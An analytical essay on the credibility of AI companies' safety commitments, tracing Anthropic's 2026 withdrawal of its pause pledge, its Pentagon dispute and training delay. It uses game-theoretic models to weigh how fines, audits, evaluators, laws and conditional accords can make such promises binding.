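Those critics object to how other people at Anthropic had described the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.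 Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

Mowshowitz argues that some people relied on what they heard when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and that others accepted its place in the AI race because it had said it would stop if things became dangerous. He thinks the same thing had happened earlier, when many people believed that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they heard that it had never promised not to. In both cases, he says, the company benefited from a belief that it did not correct.

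Karnofsky has replied that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and who acted on it. That is a fair request, although private conversations leave few records. Anthropic's own documents mostly support the critics on how it presented the pledge. Anthropic called its pledge to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy it was adopting unilaterally, so it could expect people to think it would pause whatever its rivals did. The documents support Karnofsky on whether Anthropic was allowed to change the policy, because they set out a procedure for doing so. Anthropic followed that procedure, but the change was far larger than the "incremental" ones it had told people to expect.

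The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks that if Anthropic had paused only because of it, the company would have looked as though it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He would like Anthropic to stop for other reasons. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it needed to break the rule. Neither wants the company to keep the pledge merely because it made one, but both want it to lose some trust for making a promise it was never likely to keep, even if withdrawing that promise was right.

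Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, narrowly support Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge, explain why and publish more about its risks. Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the pledge and paused. Keeping the pledge and using the escape clause when the time came would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. But Williams and Freund also think something valuable has been lost. If a company had paused because its own model was too dangerous, governments might have heeded the warning. They don't expect the same effect from a report in which a company judges the risk unacceptable and then explains why it is going ahead.

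Anthropic may have lost less trust because OpenAI had loosened its own framework ten months earlier. But Anthropic had told people it was different, so those who believed it had more reason to be disappointed.

### Can a promise be a commitment if its maker may rewrite it?

Whether the pledge was a commitment in the strict sense depends on what Anthropic stood to lose by abandoning it. The policy was formally easy to change. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy had to propose the change. The board then had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to keep the company to its mission, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect. Apart from this procedure, only the prospect of embarrassment discouraged Anthropic from abandoning the pledge.

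Karnofsky had counted on that embarrassment to make a company work hard to meet a standard it had publicly linked with safety, even if it could legally drop the standard. This is the temptation condition again, with embarrassment as the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would lose 9 from damage to its name if it broke a promise. It will keep the promise if doing so means losing 2 through extra engineering and annoyed customers, burdens Anthropic accepted for ASL-3, but not if it means losing 50 by pausing for a year or more while competitors continue, which the higher levels might have required. According to Anthropic, the think tank RAND regards the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

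The same document therefore committed Anthropic firmly to the next set of safeguards but hardly at all to a long pause. Well-informed outsiders could see this in advance. Williams and Freund say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, says he never gave the policy any credence. Outsiders who took the pledge at face value wrongly treated a promise kept under light pressure as evidence of what Anthropic would do under heavy pressure.

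An opportunist would probably have rewritten the policy too. But it might have done so more quietly, or kept the popular promise and looked for a loophole later, so Anthropic's openness counts slightly in its favour. A developer of the committed type, however, would have kept the pledge at least until the escape clause applied. Since February 2026, observers have had good reason to think that Anthropic does not treat its published rules as binding once its leaders believe those rules are mistaken.

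### The Pentagon's demand

On the day the new policy appeared, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic accepted most military uses, but the limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude already ran on classified networks.

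The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic ruled out, and argued that the law already set the limits and that a private supplier should not be able to veto military decisions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with scattered personal data that the government can simply buy, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

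The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had kept similar limits, though critics doubted that its wording was as strict as Anthropic's.

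Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. But the Pentagon had also relied on a separate procurement law, and only an appeals court in Washington can review a designation made under it. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies, but not as a Pentagon contractor. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

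The contract was a small part of what Anthropic had at stake, with a maximum value of less than 2% of the company's revenue in the following quarter. The designation was much more serious because many of Anthropic's customers and partners also sell to the military. The company told the court it could lose billions of dollars. Hegseth had threatened this penalty before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking.

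Even so, an opportunist might also have refused. Many of Anthropic's staff had joined because of its principles, and some could have left if it had given way. Customers approved too. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, a rare sign of customers rewarding a developer for standing by a principle. But Anthropic could not have counted on this, and most companies that depend on government goodwill would have looked for wording that satisfied the Pentagon. The refusal is therefore the strongest evidence in the company's favour. Mowshowitz, who was so critical of the rewritten policy, gives the company credit for refusing.

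In the same week, Anthropic withdrew a principle that could have required a long pause and defended its refusal to allow two uses of Claude. The difference between the two commitments helps explain why. The refusal left the rest of the company's business intact, and it did some good even if a competitor stepped in, because Claude would not be used in those ways. A long pause would have stopped the company's main work, and its leaders thought pausing would achieve nothing unless others paused too. Anthropic seems to hold more firmly to limits on what it will take part in than to promises whose value depends on what its rivals do.

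### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Five days earlier METR, which had received internal data from Anthropic, had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and late 2025.

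Karnofsky had worried that a company might be tempted to keep quiet about the threshold to avoid trouble. But by November Anthropic had little to gain from silence, so even an opportunist would probably have made the announcement. An outside evaluator had just published a similar conclusion, and a company that leaves important facts out of a securities filing can face lawsuits. Investors may even have read the announcement as good news.

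The timing matters more for the February rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, the threshold in the third version was also in the old policy, as the higher of its two levels for AI research. Karnofsky understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft at that level, and he thought no company could achieve this in time without something like a pause. Anthropic withdrew the promise less than nine months before November 2026, when under the old policy it would probably have had to stop, invoke the escape clause, or find a reason to say that it had not reached the threshold.

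This was deliberate. Anthropic's leaders thought in February that there was a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years, and they said they wanted to restructure the policy first. The company could have been giving people fair warning, or abandoning its commitments just before it had to act on them. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the rewrite does little to show whether Anthropic was opportunistic or had sincerely changed its mind.

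On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the news site The Next Web, the organisers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the withdrawal of its pledge to pause. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they cannot all have had the same complaint. The number of signers is evidence of how much goodwill the company had lost, but it does not tell us how many of them had ever relied on its promises.

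Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety concerns, spoke to them. The listing still went ahead, and Anthropic did not need money from most of those who felt let down.

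### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up about half its lead.

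Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, so the company has committed to less than a quarter of the wait it recommends for everyone. This fits the February policy, which also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do.

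Readers raised doubts within hours. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". Developers alternate between pretraining and later stages of training, so Anthropic might have planned to spend those weeks refining models it had already pretrained. Another reader noticed that the delay would end at about the time a new Congress took office. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn, and thought that Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, Anthropic gave up less by waiting than it would have in a closer race.

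Other readers were less suspicious. One argued that if the company were secretly carrying on as usual during the delay, an employee would probably expose it. Another thought that faking a pause would destroy the remaining trust in the company for little gain, unless its leaders believed they were only months from winning the race. That exception weakens the argument, because a company that has just announced that AI is accelerating its research is more likely than most to believe this.

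Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors reward a company for delaying, an opportunistic company will delay too, so the delay is no longer a costly signal and outsiders learn nothing from it about the company's motives.

But a rise in the share price does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. One morning's trading is a noisy measure, and investors learned at the same time about the legislation Amodei was proposing. They may have thought that better security would protect the company's most valuable asset, or that only a company with a comfortable lead could afford to wait. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption, so investors may have been relieved to hear that the company was tightening security. The test is what the managers expected when they chose to delay,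 not how the market later reacted. They could reasonably have feared that investors in a newly listed company would punish any slowdown.

The rise does make the next delay a weaker signal, because Anthropic's managers and their rivals have seen investors reward one and will be less afraid to announce another. Observers may therefore learn less from a short delay with a good press release in 2027 than they did in 2026. They would learn more if Anthropic kept to a delay while losing customers to a competitor.

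In April, Mowshowitz had written that he would publicly admit he had misjudged Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that was importantly costly. It is debatable whether a six-week pause, with no visible loss so far, is either extended or importantly costly. After the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at some near-term cost and sometimes does not.

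### A third type

Amodei presented the delay as a choice, not as something the Responsible Scaling Policy required. It therefore cannot show that Anthropic keeps promises, though it can still be evidence of what the company cares about.

The game theory of reputation mostly contrasts a committed type with an opportunist, but Anthropic's record is easier to explain with a third type. A developer might care about safety and accept losses for it, but follow its leaders' judgement of what is safest at the time, whatever it has published. Suppose an observer at the start of 2026 thought all three types equally likely. The table applies Bayes' rule to the year's main episodes, using invented but plausible chances that each type would have acted as Anthropic did. With the committed type first and the opportunist last, these chances are 5%, 60% and 80% for withdrawing the pledge, 95%, 80% and 30%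 for refusing the Pentagon, and 50%, 50% and 25% for the delay.

| After | Keeps its published rules | Follows its own judgement of what is safe | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Withdrawing the pledge to pause | 3% | 41% | 55% |
| Refusing the Pentagon | 6% | 63% | 31% |
| The six-week delay | 7% | 74% | 19% |

The last row would match the one above it if an opportunist that expected the share price to rise would have delayed as often as the others. Different assumptions would change all of these figures, but not the general pattern. Sacrifices can persuade people that Anthropic means well while doing almost nothing to persuade them that it will follow its next written rule. As Mowshowitz puts it, there is more hope in a lab that takes a stand now than in one that says it will later.

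Anyone who relies on a developer of this type has to predict what its leaders will believe, and those beliefs can change with new evidence, new leaders or a very large temptation. Judgement is also easier to bend than a rule, because people who stand to gain from carrying on will find reasons to think it is safe. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise to pause depends only on a belief held inside the company, so outsiders could never show that Anthropic had broken it.

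## What can hold a promise in place when reputation is too weak?

Even when a promise is clear enough to check, outsiders will miss some breaches, but the temptation condition, g ≤ δL/(1 − δ), assumed that they see every one. Suppose instead that they discover a breach with probability d, and that a developer they catch also pays a fine F. The developer then keeps its promise when

g ≤ d(F + δL/(1 − δ)).

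The promiser in the earlier example, with an effective discount factor of 0.63, values future trust at 1.7. If outsiders discover half of all breaches, the risk of losing that trust deters only temptations of up to 0.85. Deterring a temptation of 3 would then require a fine of about 4.3 for each discovered breach.

| Chance of discovery (d) | Largest temptation that reputation alone deters | Fine needed to deter a temptation of 3 |
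|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.43 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| 75% | 1.28 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.53 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1.70 | 1.3 |

Better monitoring alone can't make this promise credible, because a gap of 1.3 would remain even if every breach were discovered. A fine can, but it has to be very large if most breaches go undetected. A prompt fine also still deters breaches near the end of a race, when lost trust matters least. Even a developer that no longer cared about trust would resist a temptation of 3 if it had a 50% chance of paying a fine of 6.

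### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons.

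New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with higher fines for repeat offences. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. A code of practice sets out one way to do this, which includes writing a safety framework and keeping to it. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

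The fines look very different when set against Anthropic's revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 11 minutes, then 34 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | About 11 days |

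Suppose releasing a model early is worth $300 million to a developer, and outsiders discover half of all breaches. To deter this, the fine and the lost trust together have to come to $600 million. The American fines would add almost nothing to that total. The European maximum, roughly $1.4 billion for Anthropic at this pace of revenue, would be enough without any loss of trust, although regulators seldom impose the maximum. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators reduced the top penalty in SB 53 from $10 million, but even the original figure was less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue.

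The state laws probably do more by making breaches easier to discover. SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and forbids some false statements about catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster notes that developers must give yearly notice of whistleblower rights to the staff who handle such incidents, and that a whistleblower can expect monthly updates on the company's investigation. The law also lets California's attorney general take a dispute to court, so a judge rather than the developer can decide what a framework means. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers could become an early test.

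People harmed by a model can sue too. In his November essay, Amodei argued that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from such lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability alone is not enough. A company owes damages only if someone is harmed, so one that breaks its promise to run tests pays nothing if it is lucky. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, and the rest would never be paid.

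Congress could also override the state laws. Gallagher reports that the White House recommended this in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Until Congress settles this, developers have some reason to treat the state penalties as temporary.

### Why a binding promise may be a smaller one

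Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. SB 53 therefore enforced only the vaguer of the two policies. Any company's lawyers would advise it not to risk penalties for promises it doesn't have to make. Hostility to regulation is an unlikely explanation for the vagueness, because Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

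A fine can lead an opportunist to promise less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong safety promise brings a developer 0.4 in goodwill, and there is a 20% chance that keeping it will later mean giving up a gain of 3. If the developer breaks the promise, it can expect to lose 0.85 in trust, as in the case above where outsiders discover half of all breaches.

- If it promises nothing, it can take the gain freely whenever the chance arises, which is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.
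- If it makes the promise voluntarily and breaks it when tempted, it gets 0.4 + 0.2 × (3 − 0.85) = 0.83.
- If the promise carries a fine of 4.3, breaking it gains nothing, and the developer is left with 0.4.

The developer drops its voluntary promise once the promise becomes binding. If it would have broken the promise under pressure anyway, the public loses little except a false sense of security. But a voluntary promise can have useful effects before the developer faces that much pressure. Anthropic built its safeguards against biological misuse partly because a published policy required them, and a company that had cut its policy down to avoid fines might not have built them.

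Legislators can prevent this by setting minimum commitments that every framework must contain. Gallagher favours substantive standards for this reason. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher concedes that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards themselves, and points to accounting, where an expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would set the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

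### Who will do the checking?

An auditor can make a broken promise more likely to be discovered, but only if there is a demanding rule to check. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

American states have started to require audits anyway. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that a 2026 Illinois law requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and includes rules on publishing the results. California will set standards for auditors and bar unregistered ones, while Virginia is studying how to license auditors.

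Few people are available to do this work yet. Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, complains that Illinois has ordered audits from a profession that does not exist. California's legislators had the same worry in 2025. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give the new industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law does not require audits.

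Auditors also have to be trustworthy, and the main assurance of that is again their reputation. The Transparency Coalition notes that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk of ruin did not deter Andersen. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so according to the temptation condition Andersen should have protected its name. However, the partners who handled Enron depended on that client far more than the firm as a whole did, and they may have thought that nobody would find out.

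An AI auditor with only six or seven large developers as clients will depend on each of them much more than Andersen depended on Enron. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is reasonable, although her company sells accredited AI assessments and she would benefit from strict entry requirements. A regulator could reduce auditors' dependence on their clients by assigning auditors to developers or by paying the auditors from an industry-wide levy.

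### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees the records the company has kept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Lotz reports that these evaluators have "employee-like access", and Amodei wants the law to require the same of other developers. An evaluator who is present during the work may notice when a company leaves bad test results out of what it publishes.

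METR's November review of Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. METR did its job as an evaluator by saying publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI progress at the company had sped up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers had to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. METR's word is better than Anthropic's because METR has less to gain from a flattering answer, though it still depends on companies to keep giving it access.

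Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound, but outside readers can't check what was removed. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty when a country has good reason to keep information secret. A government office with no model to sell could read the full version and confirm that the redactions hide nothing that would change the result.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

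Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company is entitled to protect real secrets. But other employees may become more cautious either way, and the three said they feared this had already happened. If that caution cut the chance of discovery from 50% to 25%, the fine needed to deter a temptation of 3 would rise from 4.3 to 10.3. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not to private evaluators. A contract between developer and evaluator could fill that gap by stating in advance what employees may tell the evaluator.

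### When users stop checking

Customers can also watch a developer. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when watching takes effort, and treats trust as checking less often. Users and developers deal with each other over r rounds. Some users always adopt the product without checking, and others check it and leave if it is unsafe. A developer earns b each round a user adopts its product. Safety costs it c per round, and it suffers a penalty v if it sells an unsafe product to a willing user.

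With users who never check, a safe developer earns b − c per round and an unsafe one earns b − v. With users who check from the start, the unsafe developer makes only one sale, so its average falls to (b − v)/r. Suppose b = 4, c = 1, v = 0.5 and r = 10. The unsafe developer then earns 3.5 per round with users who never check, compared with 3 for the safe developer, but only 0.35 with users who check. If every user belongs to one of these two groups, the unsafe developer earns more than the safe one when more than about 84% of users never check.

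Checking is a burden, though, so when every product is safe, a user who skips it does slightly better. Users who copy their most successful neighbours will therefore check less until unsafe products become profitable again. If the penalty were 1.5 instead of 0.5, a developer selling unsafe products would earn only 2.5 even from users who never check, so a decline in checking would no longer make that tempting. Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI emerges when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and occasional checking isn't too burdensome for users. A user who checks the first three of ten rounds, and each later one with a probability of 10%, bears on average only 37% of the burden of checking every round.

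In the model, a user who checks learns whether the product is safe. But ordinary customers can see only that a chatbot gives bad answers, not whether it would help a terrorist. The victims of an attack may never have been customers. Both groups need someone else to check whether the product is safe.

Journalists and watchdogs are candidates, and Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model them as people with interests of their own. A commentator can pay c to investigate a developer, or guess and be wrong with probability p. If a correct verdict earns the commentator a benefit B and a wrong one costs W, investigating pays when

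c ≤ p(B + W).

Suppose B + W is 10. If guesses are wrong 30% of the time, the commentator will spend up to 3 on an investigation. If nearly all developers behave well, so that calling them all safe is wrong only 5% of the time, the limit drops to 0.5. So commercial media may lose interest just when a developer's good record has made people complacent. A nonprofit such as the Midas Project is less likely to stop investigating, because its donors pay it to look for breaches.

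### Promises that depend on rivals

None of these supports removes the temptation to break a promise, which often comes from a competitor. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what developers do about safety, recommends conditional commitments for measures that would help if every developer took them but would be expensive and ineffective for one alone. The developer promises to act if it receives assurance that all other frontier developers will too, and explains how they could provide that assurance.

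Suppose two developers each get 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A developer that promises to hold back whatever happens risks getting 0 for years, but if it promises to hold back only while its rival does, it can return to racing and get 1. The conditional promise also penalizes cheating. A developer that cheats gains 1 for a year, but once its rival finds out, both go back to racing and the cheater loses 2 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.63, those later losses add up to 3.4, so a 30% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating even without a fine.

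An escape clause can produce the same behaviour as a conditional promise when developers all know what the others are doing. When they don't, a developer with an escape clause remains bound until it can show that a rival has stopped complying, whereas a conditional promise doesn't bind it until somebody shows that its rivals have joined. The escape clause is therefore safer for the public in a period of doubt, but it leaves the developer more exposed to competition.

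A conditional promise is less likely to take effect the more rivals have to join. If five other developers must all join, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the promise has only a 59% chance of taking effect. Any one of them can block it, including a developer too far behind to matter. The promise could instead take effect once developers with, say, four fifths of the industry's computing power have joined, as long as an outsider can measure that share.

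### The accords of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that the companies should set up: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

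The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Because they all signed the same text, none had to fear taking on the burden alone. But the published terms don't release one company if another breaks its promise, and no Chinese developer signed.

On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had resigned before the companies agreed to any deadline, so his successor will have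 to keep the promise.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker in this respect. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. A company could therefore do no outside testing and say that none had been appropriate. According to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

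### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Neither accord asks companies to slow down together, and American competition law is one reason to avoid such a promise. The law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

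Antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own, including after it sees a rival slow down. Announcing that it will slow down if a rival does is riskier. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon booklets, told investors on a public call that it would stop a price war if its rival responded suitably. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. A concern for safety is not a sure defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would make structures unsafe.

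A promise not to train a dangerous model until it is secure differs from a plan to raise the price of coupons, and a court might well agree, but companies plan for the chance that it won't. Competition lawyers are most likely to advise against the same conditional promises that game theory favours. A law that imposes the same pause on everybody avoids this problem, because the companies are then obeying a statute rather than coordinating with each other. Without such a law, regulators could say in advance which kinds of safety agreement they would not challenge. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

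Developers can also influence one another without an agreement. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. This kind of influence is also likely to spread practices that help with recruiting much faster than it spreads long delays that make a company lose its lead.

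### Writing a promise that can earn a reputation

The way a safety promise is written affects how much it depends on fines and inspectors. Outsiders can detect a breach more easily if the promise names something they can observe and gives a date. Listing the exceptions in advance makes it harder for a company to invent one later. An outside judge keeps the company from judging its own compliance, and a requirement to give notice of changes keeps it from dropping the promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

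One clause in the December statement shows what is usually missing. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance with the accord, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Test | The clause as written | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders observe it? | Only if the company chooses to announce the meeting | The company publishes the committee's findings on each control within 14 days |
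| Does it have a date? | Yes, for the meeting | The auditor's report has one too |
| Does it state its exceptions? | No, but "aim" excuses any failure | One delay of up to 60 days, if the auditor says in writing that it needs more time |
| Who decides whether the company kept it? | The clause names only the company's own board committee | The auditor, whose verdict the company must publish |
| How can the company change it? | The clause sets no procedure | After 90 days' public notice, with the old and new wording side by side |

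A notice requirement constrains a developer more when the notice must come well before the change takes effect. SB 53 allows a developer to publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, so the developer could weaken a rule and release a model before publishing the change. For the developer whose safeguards needed three more months while a rival was weeks from release, 90 days' advance notice would have made the amendment useless for that model, because the safeguards would have been about ready by the time it took effect.

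The stronger version would still be easy to keep, since it only requires holding a meeting and publishing the findings. Observers would learn much more if the company also promised that when the auditor finds a failed control, the company will not release the affected model until the auditor confirms the repair. Sooner or later, keeping that promise would mean delaying a product, and everyone could see whether the company waited.
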